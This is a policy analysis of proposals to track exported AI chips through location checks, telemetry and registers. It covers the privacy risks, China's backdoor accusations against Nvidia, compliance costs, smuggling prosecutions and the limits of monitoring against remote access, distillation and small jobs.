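Location data would expose little about a commercial cloud company, which usually advertises where its data centres are, but a defence ministry has more to hide. If a government bought 2,000 GPUs for its intelligence service, anyone who broke into a register containing the site's address would learn where that service does its computing. The address would also help an enemy attack the site in wartime, and Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres showed that data centres can be targets. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that a tracking system could do more to "broadcast sensitive locations than to protect them". The danger comes mainly from the register, though, because a delay check accurate to about 100 km does not single out a building.

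Utilisation data can reveal a company's plans. Suppose a rival learned that a developer had run 10,000 H100s on one job for 90 days. At 40% of peak speed, that is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so parameters times tokens would be about 5 × 10²⁴. If the rival guessed 15 trillion training tokens, it would estimate that the model had around 340 billion parameters. It would also know when the run ended, and so roughly when to expect a new product.

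More detailed readings reveal more about the work being done. The best classifier in the MIT experiment could usually tell what kind of neural network a job was training. Its designers wanted to help people manage clusters, but a spy with the same readings and enough labelled examples could use the same method. The power-cable and counter experiments of 2026 likewise showed that an observer can often tell training from other work. These researchers identified the kind of work but did not recover a model's weights or the text that customers sent to it.

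Tenant data is the most commercially sensitive. Competitors could use a cloud company's customer list to find sales prospects, and multiplying each customer's chip-hours by the market price gives a good estimate of their bill. Tenant data can also expose a state's projects. If a ministry of energy hired nuclear physicists and started renting thousands of GPUs a month later, a foreign intelligence service would suspect that the GPUs were for nuclear work.

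### Collecting less

Regulators could do much of their work with less data than this. The simplest option is to record only the country a chip is in, or only that it is not in a forbidden one. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur could record whether a chip replied within 12.5 milliseconds, which is too fast for any signal to have reached China and returned. It could then delete the exact time, because someone who collected the times from several landmarks could narrow down the site. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), written by a former policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that such a check can confirm a location without sending any other data. That is nearly right, but the landmark also receives the chip's identity and usually its internet address.

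The drawback is that officials would miss an illegal move from Johor to Thailand. They could partly make up for this by requiring the operator to keep each chip's exact address and produce it if the chip failed a check.

To report how chips are used, operators could send totals instead of raw readings. Hourly averages would hide the pattern of a training run from spies, but also from the regulator. Monthly chip-hours are a better starting point than detailed readings, and officials could ask for finer data about a customer whose total gave them a reason.

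Even a site's total use can reveal how much an individual customer uses. If a site has two tenants and publishes its total, each tenant can subtract its own share and learn the other's. An operator could avoid this by sending totals only to the auditor, naming customers that have ties to restricted countries or rent very large amounts, and combining all other customers on one line.

An independent auditor would withhold the details from both Nvidia and the US government until a chip was unaccounted for, but it would be an obvious target for hackers. It could store owners' names and chip readings in separate systems, linked by a code, so that a thief would have to break into both. It could also delete old readings. Fleet Intelligence keeps data for a year by default, but comparing missing chips over two months requires far less. But the auditor would have to keep the records of any site under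 investigation, because BIS investigations take years.

Technical limits on access to the data are not enough without legal limits on its use. The June 2026 U.S. House version of the Chip Security Act would apply the confidentiality clause of the 2018 export control law to the new data. It would also require the Commerce Department to ask the public how companies should share information securely, and to give priority to confidentiality when it considers stronger mechanisms. These provisions would help prevent leaks to competitors, but they would not bar American officials from using the data for other purposes, such as trade negotiations, which is what a foreign government would worry about. Congress could restrict the data to export enforcement, require a log of every search and give companies a way to challenge misuse.

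### China's questions about the H20

In July 2025 a proposal to track chips quickly became a commercial problem for Nvidia. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might have built "backdoors" (hidden ways for someone other than the owner to get in) into chips and devices. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use chips developed in China. Two days later the White House published an AI plan that recommended exploring location checks on exported chips.

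On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator also asked for supporting documents. In a notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking features and that unnamed American experts had revealed Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely to be "already mature". The notice described no flaw in the H20 and cited no tests of the chip. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or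 control.

Nvidia risked only small fines, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company. A formal cybersecurity review would have been more serious. Chinese regulators opened one into the American memory maker Micron in March 2023. Micron failed it less than two months later, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. The regulator did not announce a review of Nvidia at the time. But within two weeks, the authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

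This is the best evidence that talk of monitoring can hurt sales, since no law required tracking on the H20, but it is poor evidence of how much. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and Geopolitechs reports that scepticism about the H20 had jumped after American officials publicly described it as outdated and its sale as a way to hold back Huawei. China is also a special case, because the controls exist to keep the best chips out of it. Nvidia has little left to lose there, since its sales to Chinese data centres were near zero by August 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

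### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia followed up with a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. The company argued that hackers would look for any such switch, and that one permanent weakness would endanger every hospital scanner and air-traffic system that uses its chips.

*Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a paper from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, uses the Clipper chip as its main historical example. The US National Security Agency introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government keep a way to decrypt them. According to the paper, a researcher at the telephone company AT&T found a major design flaw a year later, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

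The Clipper example applies much more to a kill switch than to a location check based on response delay. Clipper let officials read private messages, whereas a delay check does not let the landmark read the chip's memory or stop it. The check still needs software that answers outside requests, and that software could contain a bug. If every exported GPU ran the same code, one bug would affect all of them.

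Buyers have some grounds to suspect that a location check would be the first step towards remote shutdown. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, was planning a bill that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Asia Financial's *US Lawmakers Push Location-Tracking For High Powered AI Chips*. The IAPS report *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators could one day lock or slow down chips in restricted places, if chipmakers added that capability.

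In *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the act, says the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. The act's text is weaker, because it leaves the Commerce Department free to require a kill switch under its other powers. Supporters say they do not want kill switches, so they would give up little by accepting a flat prohibition, which would also be easier to explain in countries such as Indonesia or Germany.

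Nvidia also distinguished hardware controls from optional software that the user controls, but its own policy has since blurred that distinction. Fleet Intelligence is read-only and its agent's code is public, so it is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. But since 30 November 2026, specialised cloud companies outside the United States have had to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company has not given a start date or explained how it will check locations during audits. A cloud company in Frankfurt cannot yet tell whether its contracts allow it to send the required data to Nvidia.

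### American oversight of other countries' data centres

Chinese academics have made a broader case against American monitoring. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines the draft rule that would have sorted exports by size. The US government withdrew the draft on 13 March. The article says the draft would have required a buyer of more than 1,000 advanced chips to disclose its data centre's purpose, its business model, its tenants and the design of its models, and calls this "one-way transparency". A company that refused would probably get no chips, and one that agreed might lose its customers' trust.

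The article adds that American officials could claim the right to enter foreign data centres and read their logs, and that sites in Europe or Southeast Asia would increasingly become a US "enclave". It gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 Nvidia GPUs and would have faced US scrutiny over every site in Europe.

Much of this is inferred from press reports about a draft rule that was withdrawn before it took effect, and visits by American officials are not new. But the complaint about one-way disclosure still applies. Under the November rule, foreign data centres must explain their customer checks to American suppliers, while Malaysia's trade minister has had to ask Washington who imports chips into Malaysia.

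Fudan University also points to General Prohibition 10 of the US export regulations. Once a company knows that a chip has been part of a violation, it is barred from further transactions involving that chip, which can include servicing it. Monitoring would give companies this knowledge. If a repair firm in Penang heard that a server had failed its location check, it might have to stop work even if the cause was a faulty router. Some companies would prefer not to see the data. BIS could help by stating how long suppliers may keep servicing a chip while its owner explains a failed check.

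American technology companies make a commercial version of this argument. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, writes in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free". He says that allies already have what he considers unfounded doubts about American technology, and that some governments have banned certain American software from official use. ITI (2025) had made the same prediction about Chinese marketing in a letter asking Congress to support a study of location checks instead of a mandate.

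ITI's evidence concerns general distrust of American software. It includes no example of a buyer rejecting a chip because of monitoring, and there is evidence on the other side. The Emirates accepted American security conditions in 2025, including the removal of Huawei equipment, to get Nvidia's chips. Malaysia wants to collect more data on its data centres. Buyers will accept many conditions while the alternatives are worse, and Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. The risk of losing buyers will grow as Chinese chips improve.

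Flynn objected most strongly to "workload verification", because a duty to report the tasks customers run would alarm friendly governments. He was right to single it out, since it is far more intrusive than a location check. The June 2026 text no longer requires Commerce to study workload verification.

Letting the host country hold the data would better address worries about sovereignty. Malaysia could run the landmarks on its territory and keep the register there, reporting to BIS only the chips that nobody could account for. The U.S. House text leaves room for this, because Commerce would have to propose how the rules apply in countries that require companies to store data domestically. The arrangement would fail if local officials protected smugglers, so BIS would still need the right to run its own checks.

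### What monitoring would cost

The available estimates cover the cheaper parts of monitoring:

| Cost | Estimate | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Extra BIS staff | $12 million in total, 2026–31 | Inspecting sites and running landmarks |
| Supplying information to Commerce on request | Below $214 million a year | Companies whose duties come from a licence |
| Firmware for location checks | Under $1 million | Changes to each operator's network |
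| Landmark servers | $2.5–12.5 million a year | Investigating failed checks |
| Compliance staff, delays and lost sales | Assertions only | |

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) flags bills that would cost private companies more than a set amount, $214 million a year in 2026, and it concluded that the Chip Security Act would not. But the mandate it assessed falls only on companies that handle the chips without needing a licence and must answer the Commerce Department's questions. Budget rules don't count conditions attached to an export licence as mandates, so CBO did not estimate the cost of the security mechanisms that licence holders would have to adopt, which may be the largest cost.

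The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, has been the act's most prominent opponent. In March, SIA (2026) said it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It warned that the proposed features were complex and costly and could undermine global trust in American chips, but it did not quantify either risk. The objection to on-chip mechanisms is now much weaker, because the June text lets companies use audits or signed statements and does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes. This also affects the timetable. Some critics argued that a new chip design takes two or three years, but IAPS estimated, according to Transformer, that using keys already inside Nvidia's chips could take as little as six months.

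Staff would probably cost operators more than software. CBO assumes that a BIS employee costs $240,000 a year. If an operator employed two compliance specialists at that cost each, it would spend $480,000 a year, or $48 per GPU at a site with 10,000 GPUs and $960 per GPU at a site with 500. Monitoring would therefore favour big cloud companies. Hoefer is right that honest companies would bear most of the burden, including the work of explaining false alarms. He would rather monitor who acquires the chips and how they are used, but this would intrude more on those companies' privacy than a location check.

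Delays could cost even more. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". When asked whether it would slow business, he said that was still "to be determined". If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, a month's delay costs its owner about $1,440, more than 11 times the highest estimate for running landmarks for a year ($125 per GPU).

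The large figures cited for lost sales measure the cost of restricting whom companies may serve, not the cost of monitoring chips. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion and AMD one of up to $800 million after Washington began requiring licences for their China chips in April 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia also warned in July 2026 that limits on remote access could have "a material impact on our business", as The Standard reports. Both effects would be the same if no chips were monitored.

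### The accounts that operators must keep

Operators are already paying for one kind of monitoring. Under the November rule, a data centre that gives companies from restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that operators will have to devise a reliable way to measure TPP across all their customers. Katten's advice to track it for each customer group means keeping something like the following account, for an invented operator with linked sites in Johor and Singapore:

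| Customer | Ultimate parent | GPUs it can use | TPP that may count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics company, Johor | Shenzhen | 300 H100s | 4.75 million |
| Its sister company, Singapore | Shenzhen (same parent) | 60 B200s | 2.16 million |
| Software company training a model for a Chinese retailer | Singapore | 250 H100s | 3.96 million |
| University | Japan | 2,000 H100s | None |

The Shenzhen group has 6.9 million TPP, and all the restricted access together comes to 10.9 million, below the limit of 12 million. If the sister company asks for 40 more B200s, filling the order would raise the group's total to 8.3 million, still under the limit, but the combined total to 12.3 million. Because BIS may count unrelated customers together, a cautious operator would apply for a licence or turn the order down. An operator whose tenants can add GPUs automatically at busy times would need to cap how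 many they can add.

The software company's row is the hardest to fill in. The operator sees a Singapore firm and would have to learn about the retailer from that firm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may give operators no right to ask. Operators may have to amend those contracts, and their customers may then have to change the terms they offer their own clients. The law firm also advises companies to record how they decide which sites are linked, settle who is responsible for licences and reports, and estimate how much revenue they would lose if a service had to stop.

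To answer these questions, a software company would have to name its clients to a cloud provider that may sell competing software. An outside accountant could check the client list and certify that it contains no company from a restricted country, or tell the provider only how much TPP clients from restricted countries account for. BIS would have to confirm that it accepts such a certificate as "sufficient information", the standard the rule sets for suppliers.

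### Would verified chips be easier to sell?

Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders on 18 June 2026 in support of the Chip Security Act, arguing that location checks would bring more sales and faster export approvals (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). If an exporter could show that its chips had stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia, officials would have less reason to refuse the next order. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that chip owners could similarly use location reports to prove that they had not diverted their chips.

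The reasoning is sound, and the cost of delay suggests that a licence granted a month sooner would pay for years of location checks. But current rules do not offer faster licences in return for such checks. In the five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, a buyer is exempt from the new licence requirement if its parent company is American. A Malaysian cloud company that enrolled every GPU in Fleet Intelligence would still need a licence. The easing for the Emirates in July likewise depended on a list of trusted companies. Under the June text, Commerce would report to Congress any recommendations it had for looser rules on chips with security mechanisms, but it would not have to make any.

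Sellers would respond to a firm offer from BIS. Rudometkin told Martin that his company would install Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval. BIS could test the supporters' claim by promising a decision within 30 days to buyers that accept continuous checks, then comparing how many of their chips go missing with losses elsewhere.

The six companies would also profit from a mandate. One of them, GeoComply, checks that customers of Amazon Prime Video, the betting company FanDuel and the BBC are in places where those services may operate. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* now advertises similar checks to chip exporters and promotes the Chip Security Act. The companies may still be right about demand, but their forecast of larger deals should carry about as much weight as the chipmakers' forecast of lost ones.

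Companies that sell location-check software may gain less than they hope, because Nvidia gives its own away. Operators that rely on Nvidia's software for export approval would have another reason to keep buying its chips. The Commerce Department could prevent that by publishing a standard for location checks and accepting any product that meets it.

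## What monitoring cannot prevent

A published standard would make location checks easier to buy and trust, but they would still miss some misuse. Suppose regulators had everything they could reasonably ask for: a register of serial numbers, timed location checks, telemetry, attestation, customer lists, and an auditor who compared them every month. This system would work best against a company that has to keep buying chips, and would do almost nothing about someone who needs only a few.

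| Misuse | What the auditor would see | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A front company sends its first order to China | Chips that never come online | Detected late |
| The same company orders more | Unexplained gaps from the first order | Stopped, if suppliers act on the gaps |
| A data centre openly rents a large cluster to a Chinese company | The customer's name and parent | Stopped, unless BIS grants a licence |
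| An intermediary rents the cluster for a Chinese company | Normal readings and the intermediary's name | Detected late or missed |
| A permitted customer trains a model and hands it to a Chinese company | A normal training run | Detected late or missed |
| A Chinese company rents less than the threshold | A lawful customer | Not stopped, because the rule allows it |
| Someone relies on a published model, distillation or Chinese-made chips | Little or nothing | Missed |
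| Someone runs a small harmful job | A job like any other | Missed |

### Smuggling by dishonest buyers

Two American prosecutions and the Megaspeed affair give an idea of what each kind of report would have added. The prosecutors' accounts are allegations.

The smaller case became public in November 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people living in the United States used a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which never handled a property deal, to buy Nvidia GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. One of the four supplied GPUs through his electronics company in Alabama. The group allegedly got 400 A100s into China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing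 H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

Location checks and utilisation reports would have shown nothing, because the smugglers had no reason to connect the A100s to either. A register of *exported* chips might also have missed them, because the sale from Alabama to Florida was domestic and the group allegedly lied about where the GPUs were going afterwards. To catch this, a register would have to track chips from the factory, including those sold inside the United States. If buyers also had to bring each chip online within 60 days, A100s sold in October 2024 would have been flagged as missing in December, which might have been early enough to stop the shipments that followed.

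The second case, the one with the fake servers, is far larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men over servers that an American manufacturer had sold to a company in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the manufacturer, but Fortune (2026) identifies one of the men, Yih-Shyan Liaw, as a co-founder of Supermicro. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. They allege that the Southeast Asian company ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes to ship to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

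The buyer claimed to be storing the servers, which gave it an excuse for why they sent no signals. In August 2025 the manufacturer sent auditors, and the conspirators allegedly showed them some of the thousands of non-working replicas they had prepared. They later set out some of the same replicas for inspectors from the Commerce Department.

An auditor who required a few servers to sign a challenge would have exposed the scheme that day, but by then the real servers were in China. A 60-day limit would have exposed it earlier, between late June and mid-July, which was still too late for the $510 million. However, the buyer had been purchasing since 2024, and gaps from its first deliveries could have stopped the later ones. Liaw and another defendant worked for the manufacturer, and prosecutors say the men deceived its compliance staff with false records. A register that relied on the seller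 to report who owned the servers would have contained the same false information.

The Megaspeed case is harder to classify. The company began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud business. US officials visited its Malaysian subsidiary's data centre in September 2024 and found some of the chips still in boxes, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese report that relays The New York Times. The officials suspected that chips were going to China but had no proof. Chips in boxes send no telemetry, so a 60-day reporting limit would have given officials the serial numbers of the chips that weren't reporting by November 2024. Nvidia did not put Megaspeed on its no-sell list until June 2025.

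More information might not have produced faster action, though. The Commerce Department was already investigating in 2024, but it did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, 26 months after the visit to Malaysia. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department also listed six linked companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and that these were the first additions to the list since October 2025. In a letter eight days before the listing, Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk. A monthly list of missing chips would have made the delay harder to defend, but officials would still have had to decide to act.

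Megaspeed also had chips that were where they should have been. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports that The New York Times found the company rented computing power to Chinese companies. Those chips could have passed every location and attestation check while Chinese companies used them.

### The wrong tenant on a chip in the right place

Chinese companies get a large part of their computing power through remote access. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that it supplied about a fifth in November 2026. The Institute for Progress puts the share at 24%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, and an analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts it at about 30%. ChinaTalk's estimate rises to a third, the equivalent of some 1.2 million H100s, when it counts only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models.

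**Intermediaries.** The November rule covers access through an intermediary, but the operator sees the intermediary's name, bills and network traffic. CBS News and the research group C4ADS found that RiCloud AI, an American partner of Nvidia with a parent in Shenzhen, had agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips to a firm that CBS described as a small whisky importer in Taiwan. If each server holds eight chips, the cluster would total about 130 million TPP, almost 11 times the rule's threshold. Its telemetry could look normal, but anyone who read the contract could see that the customer's line of business was unusual for such a lease.

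Chinese companies are already seeking access to data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious ties to China, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Industry insiders told the *Journal* that such arrangements are risky and that clusters big enough to train new models are hard to find. Large jobs attract attention even when the paperwork is in order, so know-your-customer checks should be strictest for the largest rentals.

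The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country (National Law Review, 2026), so it does not apply to chips that have never been exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), promises that companies will not get around the controls through data centres "in third countries", which leaves out the United States. Chinese companies may also lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). A system that monitors exported chips would miss all of this.

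ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. The Remote Access Security Act would address it more firmly by bringing some foreign use of computing power in the United States under export control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The House has passed the bill. It had been waiting in the Senate for more than ten months when the rule came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

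A data centre below the threshold needs no licence under the new section, and BIS does not track the total that one Chinese company rents from unrelated operators. Small separate clusters are of limited use for building the most advanced models, so ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips for that purpose. Smaller clusters are still good enough for experiments, smaller models and modest services.

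Suppliers now restrict the rental of computing power to Chinese businesses more tightly than the law does. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has started requiring partners to provide 51% of their services to customers outside China. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, distributors have since told customers that they will not sell to anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese businesses. A distributor can enforce that rule only if it learns who is renting from its customers.

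**Models supplied to a restricted company.** Suppose a Singaporean software company rents 1,000 B200s in Johor for two months, trains a model and gives a copy to a client in Shenzhen. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that the rule requires a licence for this. But the chips' readings show only a training run by a Singaporean customer, because GPU counters don't record who receives the model file.

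Officials might later learn from a model itself that a lab used restricted chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who finds signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs could get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them. These signs are useful evidence that the controls leak, but they don't identify the data centre or the supplier.

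### Can BIS enforce the November rule?

ChinaTalk's model measures the rule's success by how much later China's supply of computing power for advanced training reaches a given level than it would have without the rule. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require stopping a bit more than half. The share stopped depends on the rule's legal scope, the number of licences BIS grants and the amount that leaks through intermediaries. That share is the largest unknown in the model and accounts for about half the spread in its results.

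Three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, by ChinaTalk's count. Most of the rest is at one Oracle site in Indonesia. A few inspectors could visit all four sites every month. The Johor sites' true share is probably lower, because trackers find large sites more easily than small ones. Tenants who want to hide will presumably prefer small sites from now on.

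The exclusion for recommender systems could undo much of the rule. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a single company that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, whose app TikTok depends on a recommender system. If BIS read the exclusion broadly, much of ByteDance's computing power might qualify. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, said the exclusion could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Telemetry could show that a tenant was training something, but training a recommender is also allowed, so BIS would need to look at the software.

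The rule also has legal weaknesses. Some existing data centres must now get a licence, but WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition the licence would lift. An operator in Johor could challenge a penalty in an American court on that ground. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council issued the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. ChinaTalk doubts that it will, since President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang a week after the rule came out.

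Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, is more hopeful. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make the rule a considerable change, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. The record on licences partly supports him. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without action. This blocked roughly as much computing power as Chinese companies now rent for advanced training, and required no monitoring.

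According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the licence conditions on the H200s that Washington approves for China are difficult to audit and enforce. Inspectors in Johor can at least ask a cooperative government for help, but in Shenzhen they have to rely on the customer's certificate.

### Capabilities that need no exported chip

A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek has done. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A 16-bit copy of a model with 405 billion weights fits in the memory of two servers with eight H100s each, which together have a TPP of about 250,000, or 2% of the November threshold. Regulators who monitor training could learn that someone is building a powerful model, but they couldn't track who runs it after its weights are published.

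Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Most of the computation happened earlier, when the stronger model's owner trained it. If a developer already has a model with 70 billion parameters and trains it on 10 billion tokens of collected answers, the training takes 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. A single server with eight H100s, running at 40% of peak, would finish in about 15 days.

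No chip monitor would pick out that server. The company that owns the stronger model is better placed to notice, because the questions arrive at its own machines. Reuters reported in November 2026 that, according to a US official, Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation does not remove the need for chips. ChinaTalk points out that a company still needs a lot of computing power to offer a distilled model to large numbers of users, and the November threshold is low enough to apply to big deployments.

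American monitoring doesn't cover Chinese-made chips, since they don't run Nvidia's software or appear in an American register. Huawei makes the most powerful ones. *The Wall Street Journal* reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on them. If that works, it would show that a Chinese company can train a leading model mainly on Chinese hardware.

China is still short of AI chips. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chip this year, far fewer than its customers want. One of China's largest data centres, full of Huawei chips, has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents that its chatbot will read, and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, suspended new subscriptions in July. The shortage gives Chinese firms a reason to keep seeking smuggled and rented Nvidia chips.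 It also gives Beijing a reason to build up Huawei faster, and every Huawei chip that replaces an Nvidia one reduces the computing power that Washington can monitor.

Monitoring Nvidia's chips would also do nothing to stop Chinese companies from designing their own chips and having foreign foundries make them. The November rule deals with this through licences at the foundry, and TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to the Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

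### Small harmful jobs

Some of the harm that governments fear takes very little computing. One person with a downloaded model might use it to help write malicious software or produce thousands of fake news articles. The chip's readings would look the same if that person were using the model to write advertisements.

Better sensors would not help if harmful work produced the same readings as other work. If 1,000 GPUs in a monitored fleet of a million were doing harmful work, flagging GPUs by their readings would find them at a rate of one in a thousand, the same as picking at random. Inspectors would have to read customers' data to do better, which would be a far greater intrusion than anything in the Chip Security Act. Many small users also don't need data centre chips. They can run a modest model on a gaming card, and the June 2026 House text leaves gaming cards out.

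Records can still help after the fact. If police trace an attack to an address in a Johor data centre, they may learn from the operator's customer file who rented the machine that night. This works only if the operator checked the customer's identity and kept the file, and a monitoring law could require both.

### Why detection is not prevention

Without a remote shut-off, officials who learn that a server has disappeared can only refuse the next licence, blacklist the buyer or prosecute the people responsible, and none of these stops the server from working.

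The Florida case shows how much computing smuggled chips can do before anyone is arrested. Police made the first arrests in November 2025, some ten months after the last A100s left. At 40% of peak speed, 400 A100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in ten months, an eighth of the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The government is asking the court for the 50 H200s that never reached China, but it cannot recover the 400 A100s.

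People can also be beyond investigators' reach. One of the three defendants in the Supermicro server case is a fugitive. Alice Huang, the Megaspeed executive whom investigators interviewed in June 2025, is now reportedly in China, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says she left the company in August 2025. Because Megaspeed is blacklisted, it needs a licence to buy American goods, and BIS will probably refuse one. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the blacklisting, which therefore mainly cuts off other suppliers.

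### Raising the cost of smuggling

The better argument for monitoring is that it makes smuggling less profitable. Nanos and colleagues treat an average customs value of about $400,000 as the mark of an AI server. Suppose a smuggler buys one at that price and sells it in China for $600,000, and officials seize a share *p* of such servers on the way. The average profit per server is:

200,000 × (1 − *p*) − 400,000 × *p*

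A smuggler's expected profit falls to zero when *p*, the share of shipments seized, is one third. If Chinese buyers will pay $800,000, officials have to seize half. No enforcement agency is likely to seize that many, and most monitoring signals would arrive after delivery.

Late detection still cuts profits, because it shortens the life of a front company. If a convincing front costs $1 million to create and each order earns $2 million, a front that lasts for ten orders makes $19 million. If chips from its first order stop reporting and this exposes the front before it can place a second, it makes only $1 million, and the smugglers have to find new directors, a new office and a new bank account for every order. Monitoring is therefore most valuable when suppliers have to stop deliveries automatically, without waiting for a prosecutor.

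Direct evidence that monitoring deters smugglers is thin. Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025) reports that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia after authorities in the region tightened their smuggling controls in the summer of 2025. However, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June, which may explain why the orders stopped. The thousands of replica servers in the March 2026 indictment are a better sign of deterrence, because people do not go to such trouble unless inspections worry them. The effort also left evidence, as surveillance cameras filmed two of the alleged conspirators using a hair dryer to move labels.

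The November rule deterred companies with something to lose. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean report that Nanos and colleagues cite. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch* reports that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease in Indonesia. This all happened within weeks, before BIS had punished anyone under the rule.

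The threat of legal liability, rather than surveillance, deterred banks, chipmakers and well-known developers. It is less likely to deter a shell company, which has no reputation to lose and may plan to close within a year. The rule has also created a new smuggling risk, because data centre operators that had signed up Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and smugglers could exploit hurried second-hand sales. A register that required both seller and buyer to report each sale would be especially useful now.

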